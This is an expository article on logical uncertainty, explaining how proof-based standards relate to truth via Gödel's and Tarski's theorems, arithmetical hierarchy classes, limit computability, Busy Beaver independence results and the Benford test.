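# Undecidable sentences in logical uncertainty: when decidability can stand in for truth

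## What does it mean for a computation to settle a sentence?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of things one already knows. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic can be unsure whether a 300-digit number is prime, and a programmer can read a program's entire source code and still not know what it will print. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists who study logical uncertainty try to work out how a reasoner with limited computing power should assign probabilities to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The statistician I. J. Good was already writing about the problem in 1950.

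An account of logical uncertainty needs a standard of right answers to compare the reasoner with. Most accounts use a program that generates proofs as a stand-in for truth, the natural standard, because no program can compute mathematical truth in general. A sentence counts as right once the program proves it and as wrong once the program proves its negation. The program never proves or disproves some sentences, and it is far from obvious what a reasoner should believe about them.

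Compare these two sentences:

- The 10^100th digit of π is a 7.
- No proof from the axioms of Peano arithmetic ends in "0 = 1".

A short, well-understood program would answer the first, but only after an absurdly long time. The second amounts to the claim that Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, is free of contradiction. PA consists of a few rules for adding one, for addition and for multiplication, plus the principle of induction. Mathematicians generally believe the claim, but PA can neither prove nor refute it (assuming that PA proves no falsehoods), so a program that only lists PA's theorems will never give an answer.

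### Why probability theory has no room for doubt about a digit

Most people, if pressed, would give the first sentence a probability of about one in ten. Yuan (2016), in the mathematics blog post *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that this is odd, since the digit is fixed rather than random.

Ordinary probability theory in fact forbids the answer "one in ten". The argument is short, and Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, the paper behind much of the recent work, give it for a nearer digit of π. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, because B holds in every situation in which A does. Write φ for "the 10^100th digit of π is a 7" and suppose that φ is true. Then arithmetic proves φ, so it also proves "if 1 + 1 = 2, then φ". It follows that

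Pr(φ) ≥ Pr(1 + 1 = 2) = 1.

If φ is false, the same reasoning applied to its negation gives Pr(φ) = 0. Either way, the laws of probability require certainty before anyone has done the computation. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, because a reasoner who obeys the laws must already know every logical consequence of what it believes.

A reasoner who tries to keep both the implication rule and the modest probability reaches absurd conclusions. *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, gives an example. Suppose the reasoner assigns probability 0.5 to the googolth digit of π being odd and 0.5 to its being even. One of these claims is false, and a false claim of arithmetic implies everything, including "I win a billion dollars". The reasoner should then give winning a probability of at least 0.5 and value the prospect at 500 million dollars or more.

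The obvious repair is to apply the rule only once someone has proved the implication, and the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed something like this in 1967. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open the main question of which probabilities to use before the proof is found. The usual argument for the strict rule, that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks it a set of bets that is sure to lose, is weaker here than it looks. As Ellery Eells noted in 1990, the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the customer does not, and losing money to someone who has done a longer calculation hardly seems irrational.

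### Theories, proofs and truth

The second sentence raises a different difficulty, which requires some definitions. A *theory*, written Γ, is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with everything provable from them. A *proof* is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check whether a given sequence is a proof. "Γ ⊢ φ" means "Γ proves φ". Γ *settles*, or decides, a sentence when it proves the sentence or its negation. Otherwise, the sentence is *independent* of Γ.

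The definition of settling does not involve truth. A sentence of arithmetic is *true* when it holds in the standard model, which is the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, … with ordinary addition and multiplication. A theory is *consistent* when it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and *sound* when everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent theory can be unsound, as an example below will show, so a settled answer is guaranteed to be true only under conditions on Γ.

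How far a computation can get with a sentence depends a good deal on the sentence's form. Take a property of numbers that a program can always check in finite time. Logicians sort sentences about such properties by the quantifiers ("some", "every") in front of them:

| Class | Form | Example | What trying numbers one by one can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | some number passes the check | program p halts on input 0 (after some number of steps) | confirm it if true |
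| Π1 | every number passes the check | program p never halts on input 0 | refute it if false |
| Π2 | for every x, some y passes the check | program p halts on every input x (after some number y of steps) | neither, in general |

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, give a more everyday pair of examples. "Bob will die" behaves like a Σ1 sentence, because if it is true, everyone will eventually know it. "Bob is immortal" behaves like a Π1 sentence, because events can refute it but never confirm it. Higher classes have further alternations of "some" and "every". The sentence about π is below all of these classes, because it requires one check and no search. The consistency of PA is a Π1 sentence, namely that every number fails to encode a proof of "0 = 1".

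When a program runs for ever, PA can often prove that it does, for instance by an induction showing that a counter only goes up. Running the program, even for a billion steps, would never show this. PA therefore settles plenty of true Π1 and Π2 sentences, and you can't tell from a sentence's form alone whether PA will settle it. A well-known Π2 sentence that PA leaves open is Goodstein's theorem, which says that every member of a certain family of number sequences eventually reaches 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 using methods that go beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove it.

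### Why every theory leaves something unsettled

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, with an improvement that J. Barkley Rosser made in 1936, states that any consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some sentence of arithmetic independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* lays out the proof. Give every formula and every proof a code number, so that "x is a proof of y" becomes a relation between numbers that a program can check. Gödel then built a sentence G for which Γ proves

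G ↔ "no number encodes a proof of G".

If Γ proved G, the proof would have a code number, and Γ could prove that some number encodes a proof of G. By the equivalence, Γ would then also prove ¬G and be inconsistent. If Γ is consistent and proves ¬G, then it proves that some number encodes a proof of G. No number does, so Γ has proved a false Σ1 sentence, which a sound theory never does. Rosser replaced soundness with the weaker assumption of consistency by using a slightly more elaborate sentence.

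G is a Π1 sentence equivalent to the statement that Γ does not prove G. If Γ is consistent, it does not prove G, so G is true. A sentence is independent only relative to a particular theory, though people sometimes conclude that G cannot be proved at all. Adding G to Γ's axioms gives a theory that proves G in one line, though this larger theory has an independent sentence of its own.

The second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory with a little more arithmetic in it cannot prove its own consistency. The first half of the argument above can be carried out inside Γ, so Γ ⊢ "if Γ is consistent, then G". If Γ also proved "Γ is consistent", it would prove G, which a consistent Γ does not. This is why PA cannot prove the second of the opening sentences. Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 using a form of induction that extends past the whole numbers into the infinite ordinals,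 a principle PA lacks. PA plus the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent" is the promised example of a theory that is consistent but unsound. By the theorem, PA cannot refute the new axiom, so adding it creates no contradiction, but the axiom is false.

By Alfred Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the code numbers of the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, Gödel's construction would produce a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true", as in the ancient liar paradox, and L would be true exactly if it were not. Provability in Γ does have an arithmetical definition, and a simple Σ1 one ("some number encodes a proof"). So for any Γ, the provable sentences and the true sentences cannot be the same set. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was how Gödel first came upon incompleteness. For logical uncertainty, the theorem means that a standard of correctness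 that a program can apply cannot be truth for all of arithmetic, because any such standard would have an arithmetical definition.

The two opening sentences look almost like opposites in probability theory. Classical probability allows doubt about the consistency of PA, which PA will never settle, but not about the digit of π, which a long enough calculation would settle. A *model* of PA is any structure in which all of PA's axioms hold. The standard model is one, but since PA cannot prove its own consistency, there are also non-standard models in which "PA is inconsistent" holds. These contain the ordinary numbers followed by extra, infinitely large elements, one of which acts as a "proof" of 0 = 1. Yuan recalls a theorem, probably due to the logician Haim Gaifman, about assignments of probabilities that obey the usual laws and give PA's theorems probability 1. Every such assignment is equivalent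 to a lottery over models of PA, where Pr(φ) is the chance that φ holds in the model drawn. The digit of π is the same in every model, so the lottery leaves no doubt about it. The consistency of PA varies from model to model and can receive any probability.

No computer could run such a lottery. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program computes probabilities that obey the usual laws and give every theorem of PA probability 1. If one did, a second program could go through all sentences in order and choose either each sentence or its negation, taking whichever it first finds to have positive probability jointly with the choices already made. At least one of the two always has positive joint probability, and the negation of a theorem never does. The program would therefore list a consistent extension of PA that settles every sentence,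 which Gödel's first theorem rules out. So no machine could meet the demand of logical omniscience, which is already unrealistic for human beings.

### Two meanings of "undecidable"

Logicians use "undecidable" in two senses, which has caused a fair amount of confusion here. The survey *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) separates them. A single sentence is undecidable when a given set of axioms neither proves nor refutes it, which is independence as defined above. A family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable when no single program answers every question in the family correctly.

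The standard example of an undecidable family is Alan Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops on a given input. If some program always answered correctly, one could use it to write a program H that halts on input x exactly when program number x does *not* halt on input x. H would then halt on its own number if and only if it didn't, which is a contradiction, so no such program exists.

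In the sense that concerns programs, any single sentence is trivially decidable. For the consistency of PA, or any other sentence, either the program that prints "true" and stops or the one that prints "false" and stops is correct. As Poonen remarks, we may not know which, but a correct program exists. The same holds for any finite set of questions. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper, points out that ν questions have 2^ν possible lists of answers, that a trivial program can print each list, and that one of the lists is right.

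This matters for any account of belief that appeals to a *computable oracle*, meaning a program consulted for answers about sentences. (In computability theory, an "oracle" is usually a device with powers that no program has, but here it is just a program.) "Some computable oracle settles this sentence correctly" is true of every sentence, so it is uninformative. The phrase becomes informative when we fix the program first and then ask about infinitely many sentences. A fixed program can answer a given sentence correctly, answer it wrongly or run forever, and which of these happens depends on both the program and the sentence.

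A theorem links the two meanings. Suppose a theory has a sentence for each question in some family, and whenever it settles one of these sentences it gives the right answer. If no program answers the whole family, then infinitely many of the sentences are independent of the theory. In Poonen's presentation, the reason is that if only finitely many were independent, a program could store the answers to those in a table and answer every other question by generating theorems until the sentence or its negation appeared. Since no program decides halting, a sound theory such as PA fails to settle infinitely many sentences of the form "program p halts on input x". All of these unsettled sentences are false, because if p did halt on x, the record of its run would give a proof in PA.

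The converse fails, since a problem can be decidable even when some of its correct answers cannot be proved. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (Shiraishi 2026) considers square grids of quantum particles in which neighbours interact by a fixed rule. A rule passes at a given grid size if some state minimises the energy of all the interactions at once, and the question is whether it passes at every size. For particles with a given number d of basic states, Shiraishi proves that there is a grid size L(d) such that any rule that passes at that size passes at every size. So a program that tests only size L(d) answers correctly for all of the infinitely many rules. Shiraishi also constructs a rule that passes at every size if and only if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent. By the second incompleteness theorem, ZFC (if consistent) cannot prove that this rule passes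 at every size. The two results are compatible because no algorithm computes L(d) from d. For the d of this rule, ZFC proves that a sufficient size exists but cannot prove that any particular number is sufficient, so it cannot prove which program is correct.

The existence of a correct program is therefore too weak a basis for a standard of belief. Accounts that use proofs as their standard specify the program.

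### The deductive process

In Garrabrant and colleagues' framework the named program is a *deductive process*. It is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, one for each day, in which nothing is ever withdrawn:

D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …

One can picture the process as mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a public database. The definition does not require the listed sentences to be true, or even consistent with one another. A further condition, completeness, connects the process to a theory Γ. Call an assignment of "true" and "false" to all sentences a *world* if it respects "and", "or" and "not". The process is complete for Γ when the sentences it ever lists, taken together, rule out every world that conflicts with Γ and no others. Each theorem of Γ is then either on the list or follows from finitely many listed sentences by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone. *A Formal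 Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation of the framework, simply takes Γ to be the union of all the Dₙ.

For PA, the usual example takes Dₙ to be the set of theorems that have a proof of at most n characters. A program can compute this set by checking each of the finitely many strings of at most n characters to see whether it is a valid proof. This is hopelessly slow in practice, since an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of length 100. But the definition requires only computability, and "days" are stages of a computation, with no fixed length in hours.

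The sentences that PA settles thus form a list that a program can print. The program runs the process and prints each theorem that appears, along with its negation. But no program can tell, for an arbitrary sentence, whether it is a theorem of PA. If some program W could, we could use it to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. We would give W the sentence "program p halts on input x". If p does halt, PA proves this from the record of the run, and W outputs yes. If p does not halt, PA does not prove that it does, because PA is sound, and W outputs no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument, closer to Gödel's own, that establishes the same result for any consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic, even an unsound one.

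It does not help to ask only whether PA will ever settle the sentence. A program that could answer this would also give us W. If PA never settles the sentence, the sentence is not a theorem. If PA does settle it, we can search PA's proofs until we find one of the sentence or its negation. For the same reason, no computable function gives, for each sentence, a time by which PA must have settled it if it ever will. With such a function, we could decide whether PA ever settles a sentence by waiting until that time.

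We can work out such a day in advance for the digit of π, because the number of steps in the calculation has a known bound. Gödel's argument shows that the day never comes for the consistency of PA. Most sentences that interest mathematicians have neither guarantee. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture bearing on the distribution of the prime numbers, as a stock example of a claim with plenty of evidence and no proof. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had produced with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. For the 167 years before that, the record of known theorems had looked just as it would have if the hypothesis were independent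 of every theory in use.

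## When is a settled answer also the true answer?

For every sentence φ that a theory Γ settles, a program that lists the theorems of Γ eventually lists either φ or its negation. If Γ is sound, every theorem it proves is true, so a sentence that Γ settles is true if and only if Γ proves it.

If Γ proves φ, then φ is true, because everything a sound theory proves is true. If Γ does not prove φ, it must prove ¬φ, because it settles φ, so ¬φ is true and φ is false.

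Two sound theories therefore never settle the same sentence in opposite ways. A stronger sound theory can settle more sentences, but it agrees with the weaker theory on every sentence the weaker one settles.

Soundness is a strong assumption, though, and awkward to state. By Tarski's theorem, arithmetic has no sentence that says "everything PA proves is true." Mercier and colleagues note that arithmetic does have a formula for truth among Σ1 sentences, and another for each higher class, so one can express soundness one class at a time. For the simplest classes, a much weaker assumption than full soundness is enough to guarantee that a settled answer is true.

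### How much soundness each class needs

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, a property called Σ1-completeness. For example, suppose the sentence "some number passes this check" is true because 41 passes. Running the check on 41 is a finite computation, and a proof in PA can follow it step by step to the conclusion that 41 passes, which implies that some number passes. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker theory that is roughly PA without induction, is already Σ1-complete.

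PA also refutes every false Π1 sentence. If "every number passes" is false, then "some number fails" is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA proves it.

A consistent theory Γ that contains PA never proves a false Π1 sentence, even if Γ is unsound. Suppose Γ proved "every number passes" when 41 fails. Since Γ contains PA, it would also prove that 41 fails, so it would be inconsistent. To rely on Γ's Π1 theorems, we therefore need to trust only that Γ is consistent.

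A consistent theory can still prove a false Σ1 sentence. One example is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". A program that lists this theory's theorems will never reach a contradiction, but it will print the axiom, which is a false Σ1 sentence, and so settle the question of PA's consistency incorrectly.

Checking numbers one by one would not expose the theory's mistake. For each particular number, the theory proves that the number does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but it also proves that some number does. These results don't contradict each other, because any one proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the particular cases, which never rule out a larger number. The theory even proves its own inconsistency, since a contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in any theory that contains PA.

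In a comment under the blog post *Incompleteness ex machina*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2018) argues that even people who think some questions about infinite sets have no right answer should want their axioms to be right about arithmetic. If the axioms imply that a program halts, then it should halt when we run it. ZFC plus "ZFC is inconsistent" presumably fails this test, even though it is consistent if ZFC is.

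If a theory Γ contains PA and proves no false Σ1 sentence, it proves no false Π2 sentence either. Suppose Γ proved "for every x, some y passes", but no y passes when x is 41. Γ would then also prove "for x = 41, some y passes", which is a false Σ1 sentence.

For a consistent theory Γ that contains PA, the position is as follows:

| Class | If Γ proves the sentence | If Γ refutes it | If Γ never settles it |
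|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | true, provided Γ proves no false Σ1 sentence | false | false |
| Π1 | true | false, provided Γ proves no false Σ1 sentence | true |
| Π2 | true, provided Γ proves no false Σ1 sentence | false, provided Γ is sound | could be either |

### What follows when a theory never settles a sentence

In the last column, the absence of a proof either way determines whether the sentence is true. This follows from Σ1-completeness. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, so a Σ1 sentence that it does not settle must be false. PA therefore refutes every false Π1 sentence, so a Π1 sentence that it does not settle must be true.

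One example is the Π1 sentence "PA is consistent". PA is sound and neither proves nor refutes it, so it is true. This argument is valid but useless as evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. Anyone who knows that PA leaves some sentence unproved therefore already knows that PA is consistent.

For the same reason, PA can never prove, of any sentence, that PA will not settle it. Such a proof would yield a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. So a reasoner who relies on PA alone never gets to apply the rule "unsettled Π1 sentences are true". (What probability the reasoner should give to "PA is consistent" is a separate question.)

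ZFC does settle the sentence. ZFC proves that the set of natural numbers exists, and we can define in the language of set theory what it means for an arithmetical sentence to hold in that set. Tarski's theorem rules out such a definition only within arithmetic itself. ZFC then proves that PA's axioms hold in that set, that the rules of proof lead from sentences that hold only to others that hold, and that 0 = 1 does not hold. Therefore PA does not prove 0 = 1.

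Because the conclusion is a Π1 sentence, it is true as long as ZFC is consistent. That assumption is stronger than the consistency of PA, so the proof is unlikely to reassure anyone who seriously doubts PA. Kang and Kim observe that the difficulty recurs at each level, since proving ZFC consistent requires a still stronger theory. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, gives a computer-checked example of the next step. The type theory underlying the proof language Lean proves the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The only extra assumption is the law of excluded middle, that every statement is true or false.

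Lean can settle sentences that ZF leaves open, but how far to trust a Lean proof depends on the sentence. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis through its checker the day after he announced it and declared full confidence in the proof. Because the hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, it is true under the mild assumptions that Lean's theory is consistent and the checker accepts only genuine proofs. Kang and Kim note that the truth of a Lean theorem outside this class also depends on the soundness of Lean's theory.

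Before that proof, people sometimes wondered whether the Riemann hypothesis was independent of ZFC. A reader of Aaronson's blog pointed out in the 2018 discussion that nobody could show this without also proving the hypothesis, because an independent Π1 sentence is true. Aaronson replied with a possible exception. A proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to "ZFC is consistent" would have shown that ZFC cannot prove it (assuming ZFC is consistent) without proving it in the usual sense. The hypothesis would still have been provable from a stronger axiom that implies ZFC's consistency.

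Knowing that PA leaves a Π2 sentence open does not show whether the sentence is true. Goodstein's theorem is a true Π2 sentence that PA leaves open. A false one is "for every x, some y encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from PA". The condition on y does not depend on x, so the sentence is equivalent to "PA is inconsistent", which is false but which PA does not refute.

### Where proof and truth coincide completely

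Some kinds of sentence are always settled. The simplest are those that a finite computation decides, such as a claim about the 10^100th digit of π. PA proves such a sentence if it is true and refutes it if it is false. Every consistent theory that contains PA does the same, even PA plus "PA is inconsistent".

A more interesting case is arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger gave axioms for it and showed that they settle every sentence in this restricted language, always correctly. The language can express "every number is even or odd":

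for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1.

Presburger arithmetic cannot express "x is prime", which requires multiplying two unknown numbers. Presburger's method removes a sentence's quantifiers one at a time, each time replacing the sentence with an equivalent one, until only a calculation remains.

Alfred Tarski showed that the same approach works for the real numbers with both addition and multiplication. For example, the claim that some real number x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0 is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0, which does not contain x. Tarski found a way to do this for every formula built from polynomial equations and inequalities, so a program can determine the truth of any such sentence about the reals.

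Multiplication makes the theory of the whole numbers undecidable, but the theory of the reals is decidable even with multiplication. This is because Tarski's language cannot define the whole numbers among the reals, so it cannot express questions about programs or proofs. Adding the sine function makes the theory of the reals undecidable. One can then define π as the smallest positive zero of sine, and the integers as the numbers x for which sin(πx) = 0, so the language can express all the undecidable questions of arithmetic.

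These theories leave plenty of room for logical uncertainty. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that, for some fixed positive c, any program that decides Presburger's arithmetic takes at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentences of length n. A reasoner may therefore know a program that would find the answer but be unable to finish running it.

A consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, and whose proofs a program can list, leaves some sentence unsettled. Suppose such a theory settled every sentence in its language. A program could then decide whether any sentence φ is a theorem by listing proofs until one of φ or of ¬φ appears. One of them must appear because the theory settles φ, and only one can because the theory is consistent. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of such a theory. This is another way to reach Gödel's conclusion, in Rosser's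 stronger form.

### Answers that a program may revise

So far, a verdict has meant a proof, which is final. A weaker standard lets a program revise its answer finitely many times, as long as the last answer is right. E. Mark Gold and the philosopher Hilary Putnam each studied such programs in 1965.

This is enough to deal with the halting problem. A procedure can answer "does program p ever halt?" by running p and repeatedly printing "no" until p halts, then "yes" from that point on. If p never halts, the answer is right from the beginning. If p halts after a million steps, the answer is wrong until then and right afterwards. Every Π1 question has this form, with p searching for a counterexample, so every such question eventually gets a correct answer. This includes "is PA consistent?", which PA never settles.

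The drawback is that nothing shows when the answer is final. If p has not halted after a trillion steps, the "no" on the screen looks the same whether it is permanent or will change in the next second. No program could signal that the answer is final for every p, since waiting for the signal would then solve the halting problem. The policy also creates a problem for a reasoner whose beliefs about different sentences have to be consistent with each other.

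Logicians call a family of questions *limit computable*, or Δ2, if some program, given any question in the family, prints a sequence of answers that settles on the right one. The Π2 questions as a whole are not limit computable. Suppose that a program G could do this for the question "does p halt on every input?", given any program p. Using Gödel's device for self-reference, we can write a program q that, on input n, checks G's answers about q from stage n onwards and halts as soon as it finds a "no".

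- If q halts on every input, G must print "no" about q infinitely often, so its answers never settle on "yes", the correct answer.
- If q fails to halt on some input n, G never prints "no" about q from stage n onwards, so its answers do not settle on "no", the correct answer.

Either way G fails, so there is no such program.

Incompleteness also applies to machines that can revise their answers. Savelyev (2020) considers a machine that asserts sentences and may later withdraw them, and calls a sentence *stably* asserted if the machine asserts it at some stage and never withdraws it afterwards. If every stably asserted sentence is true, then some true sentence is not stably asserted, and Savelyev shows how to construct one from the machine's program. Tarski's theorem already implies that such a sentence exists, because stable assertion can be defined in arithmetic and truth cannot.

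### Does it help to add a good guesser?

Kang and Kim prove that having a statistical model propose candidate proofs for a proof checker to accept or reject does not enlarge the set of questions the checker can settle, even if the model were trained on every proof ever written.

The proposition covers any search for a checkable answer. Let R(a, w) be a test that a program can always carry out, such as "w is a proof of the sentence a", and let Y be the set of all a for which some w passes. A *proposer* is any program that takes a and produces a sequence of candidates for w. A computable stopping rule b(a) sets how many candidates to try. The combined procedure answers "yes" as soon as a candidate passes and "no" if the first b(a) candidates all fail.

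Every "yes" is correct, because a candidate has passed the test. But if no program decides Y, then "no" is wrong for infinitely many inputs a. If it were wrong for only finitely many, adding a table of those exceptions to the procedure would give a program that decides Y. No program decides the set of theorems of PA, so any guesser, whatever its stopping rule, wrongly answers "no" for infinitely many provable sentences.

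Dropping the stopping rule removes the wrong answers, but the procedure then sometimes gives no answer. As long as the proposer eventually generates every possible candidate, the procedure outputs "yes" for every theorem and runs forever on every other sentence. Trying all strings in alphabetical order, shortest first, gives the same result.

The argument assumes only that the proposer is computable, so it applies equally to good and bad guessers. A better guesser changes the order in which candidates arrive, and therefore how many theorems are found with given resources. In practice, this could easily matter more than the theoretical limit. The proposition also assumes a fixed theory. A guesser could suggest a new axiom, and mathematicians who adopted it might settle further sentences, but they would need some reason to think the axiom true.

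### The Busy Beaver function and the limits of ZFC

The Busy Beaver function shows how early unsettled sentences appear. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. The number of *states* measures the size of the table. With two symbols, there are (4n + 1)^(2n) machines with n states, which is 6,561 for n = 2. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any of these machines that halts when started on a blank tape. For example, BB(2) = 6 and BB(3) = 21.

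Anyone who knew BB(n) could settle every halting question about n-state machines by running each one for that many steps, since a machine still running after that will never halt. Aaronson, in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, a survey from 2020, uses this to show that a sound theory can prove only finitely many values of BB. For ZFC, the argument runs as follows:

1. Build a machine M that goes through all proofs from ZFC and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. Let N be its number of states.
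2. If ZFC is consistent, M never halts, but ZFC cannot prove this, because the proof would amount to a proof of ZFC's own consistency.
3. Suppose ZFC proved "BB(n) = k" for some n ≥ N. ZFC could also verify that M is still running after k steps, since this is a finite computation. It would follow in ZFC that M never halts, which contradicts step 2.

So ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n) for any n ≥ N, and a machine with fewer states lowers this bound. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit machine, which had 7,910 states. It relied on a claim by the logician Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. Stefan O'Rear cut the number of states to 1,919 the same month and later to 748. By August 2025, Andrew Wade had reduced it to 432.

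BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists four more records between 11 and 21 October 2026, at 335, 254, 230 and 215 states, several of them set with help from AI models. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine and used Claude to write a computer-checked proof. As of early November 2026, 215 was therefore the smallest n for which ZFC was known to be unable to prove the value of BB(n). Leaving out the axiom of choice makes no difference, because ZF and ZFC prove exactly the same machines non-halting.

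On 16 November, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, shared news of an even smaller machine, found with ChatGPT. It has 192 states and halts if and only if a set theory called New Foundations is inconsistent. The accompanying Lean proof shows that New Foundations is no stronger than a theory whose consistency ZFC can prove. ZFC can therefore prove that the machine never halts, so the machine does not improve the record for ZFC. PA cannot prove that it never halts, and so cannot prove the value of BB(192).

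The true threshold for ZFC may be far lower than 215. It is at least 6, because a computer-checked proof has established that BB(5) = 47,176,870 using methods available in ZF. In 2020 Aaronson conjectured that the threshold for ZF is at most 20. By June 2025, the values suggested in the discussion of his *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* were 7, 8 or 9.

"BB(215) = k" is in effect a Π1 sentence. It states that some 215-state machine halts after exactly k steps, which a finite check can confirm or refute, and that no 215-state machine halts later. ZFC therefore refutes every wrong value of k. If k is too small, the record of a machine that halts later refutes it. If k is too large, running every machine for k steps shows that none halts at exactly step k. ZFC also proves that BB(215) has some value. The true value is the only one ZFC never refutes, but ZFC cannot prove it, because that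 would mean ruling out infinitely many larger values at once.

Adding the true value of BB(215) to PA as an axiom would give a theory that proves ZFC consistent. The proof runs the 215-state machine, which halts only if ZFC is inconsistent, for that many steps and checks that it has not halted. BusyBeaverWiki credits the general observation to Oscar Cunningham. Aaronson uses examples like this to argue that someone who thinks BB(1000) has no definite value, because no accepted theory settles it, should be able to say at which n BB(n) stops having one. Nearly everyone agrees that BB(3) = 21 is a fact that does not depend on the choice of axioms.

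## Why do theories score beliefs by what gets decided, and what do they gain?

Most theories of logical uncertainty score a reasoner's probabilities against proofs and refutations instead of truth.

One reason is that probability theorists have long explained degrees of belief as betting prices. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 30% should be willing to pay about 30 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if it rains. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used such bets to defend the laws of probability in works published in 1931 and 1937. The bet on rain can be settled because everyone can see tomorrow whether it is raining. For a bet on a mathematical sentence, the closest equivalent is seeing a proof or refutation, and if neither ever appears, the bet is never settled.

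A bookmaker who settled bets by truth would need a way to recognise which sentences are true. Tarski's theorem rules out any program that does this for all of arithmetic, but a short program can check a proof. If bets are settled by proof instead, a theory can specify the whole game, including the payouts, as a computation.

If Γ is sound, replacing truth with proof doesn't change who gets paid, or how much, on sentences that Γ settles. A ticket that pays on proof may pay much later than one that pays on truth. The payouts can differ only for sentences that Γ never settles.

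### The Benford test

Much of the early work on logical uncertainty studied the probabilities a reasoner would converge to if it could think forever. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) point out in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* that this standard makes decidable sentences, those that can be proved or disproved, too easy. A program can give every sentence probability 0, list proofs, and raise a sentence to 1 when its proof appears. In the limit, it is right about every decidable sentence, but its probability for a theorem is uninformative until it finds the proof. If only the limit matters, the hard sentences are the independent ones, which can be neither proved nor disproved.

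A single sentence is also a poor test of early guesses, because its answer is yes or no and can't show whether 0.3 was a sensible probability beforehand. A class of similar sentences can show whether such guesses were sensible. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), the conference version of the same work, gives the example of a question from a class in which the answer has been yes 25% of the time. A reasoner with little time should give yes a probability of about 0.25. Mathematicians already reason this way. Yuan notes that, before any divisibility tests, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 690 for a 300-digit number.

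The class also has to get harder as it goes on, or the reasoner could simply work out the answers. Garrabrant and colleagues use the sentences "the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is a 1" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The arrows stand for a family of fast-growing operations:

- 3 ↑¹ k is 3 to the power k.
- 3 ↑ⁿ 1 is 3.
- For larger n and k, 3 ↑ⁿ k is 3 ↑ⁿ⁻¹ (3 ↑ⁿ (k − 1)).

3 ↑¹ 3 is 27, and 3 ↑² 3 is 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987. The next number, 3 ↑³ 3, is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt anyone will ever know its first digit.

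Every number in the sequence 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is a power of 3, and the first digits of the powers of 3 follow Benford's law. A number starts with 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is less than log₁₀(2) ≈ 0.301. The logarithm of 3ᵏ is k times log₁₀(3), and because log₁₀(3) is irrational, the fractional parts of these multiples spread evenly between 0 and 1. About 30.1% of the powers of 3 therefore start with 1. Very few of the powers of 3 have the form 3 ↑ⁿ 3, and those that do are conjectured to follow the same law, but any fast-growing sequence that follows it would serve as well.

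A program passes the *Benford test* if the probability it gives to the nth sentence tends to log₁₀(2) as n grows. The program has to answer within a time limit that can be enormous but stays at one level of the arrow hierarchy, and the sequence eventually outgrows every level.

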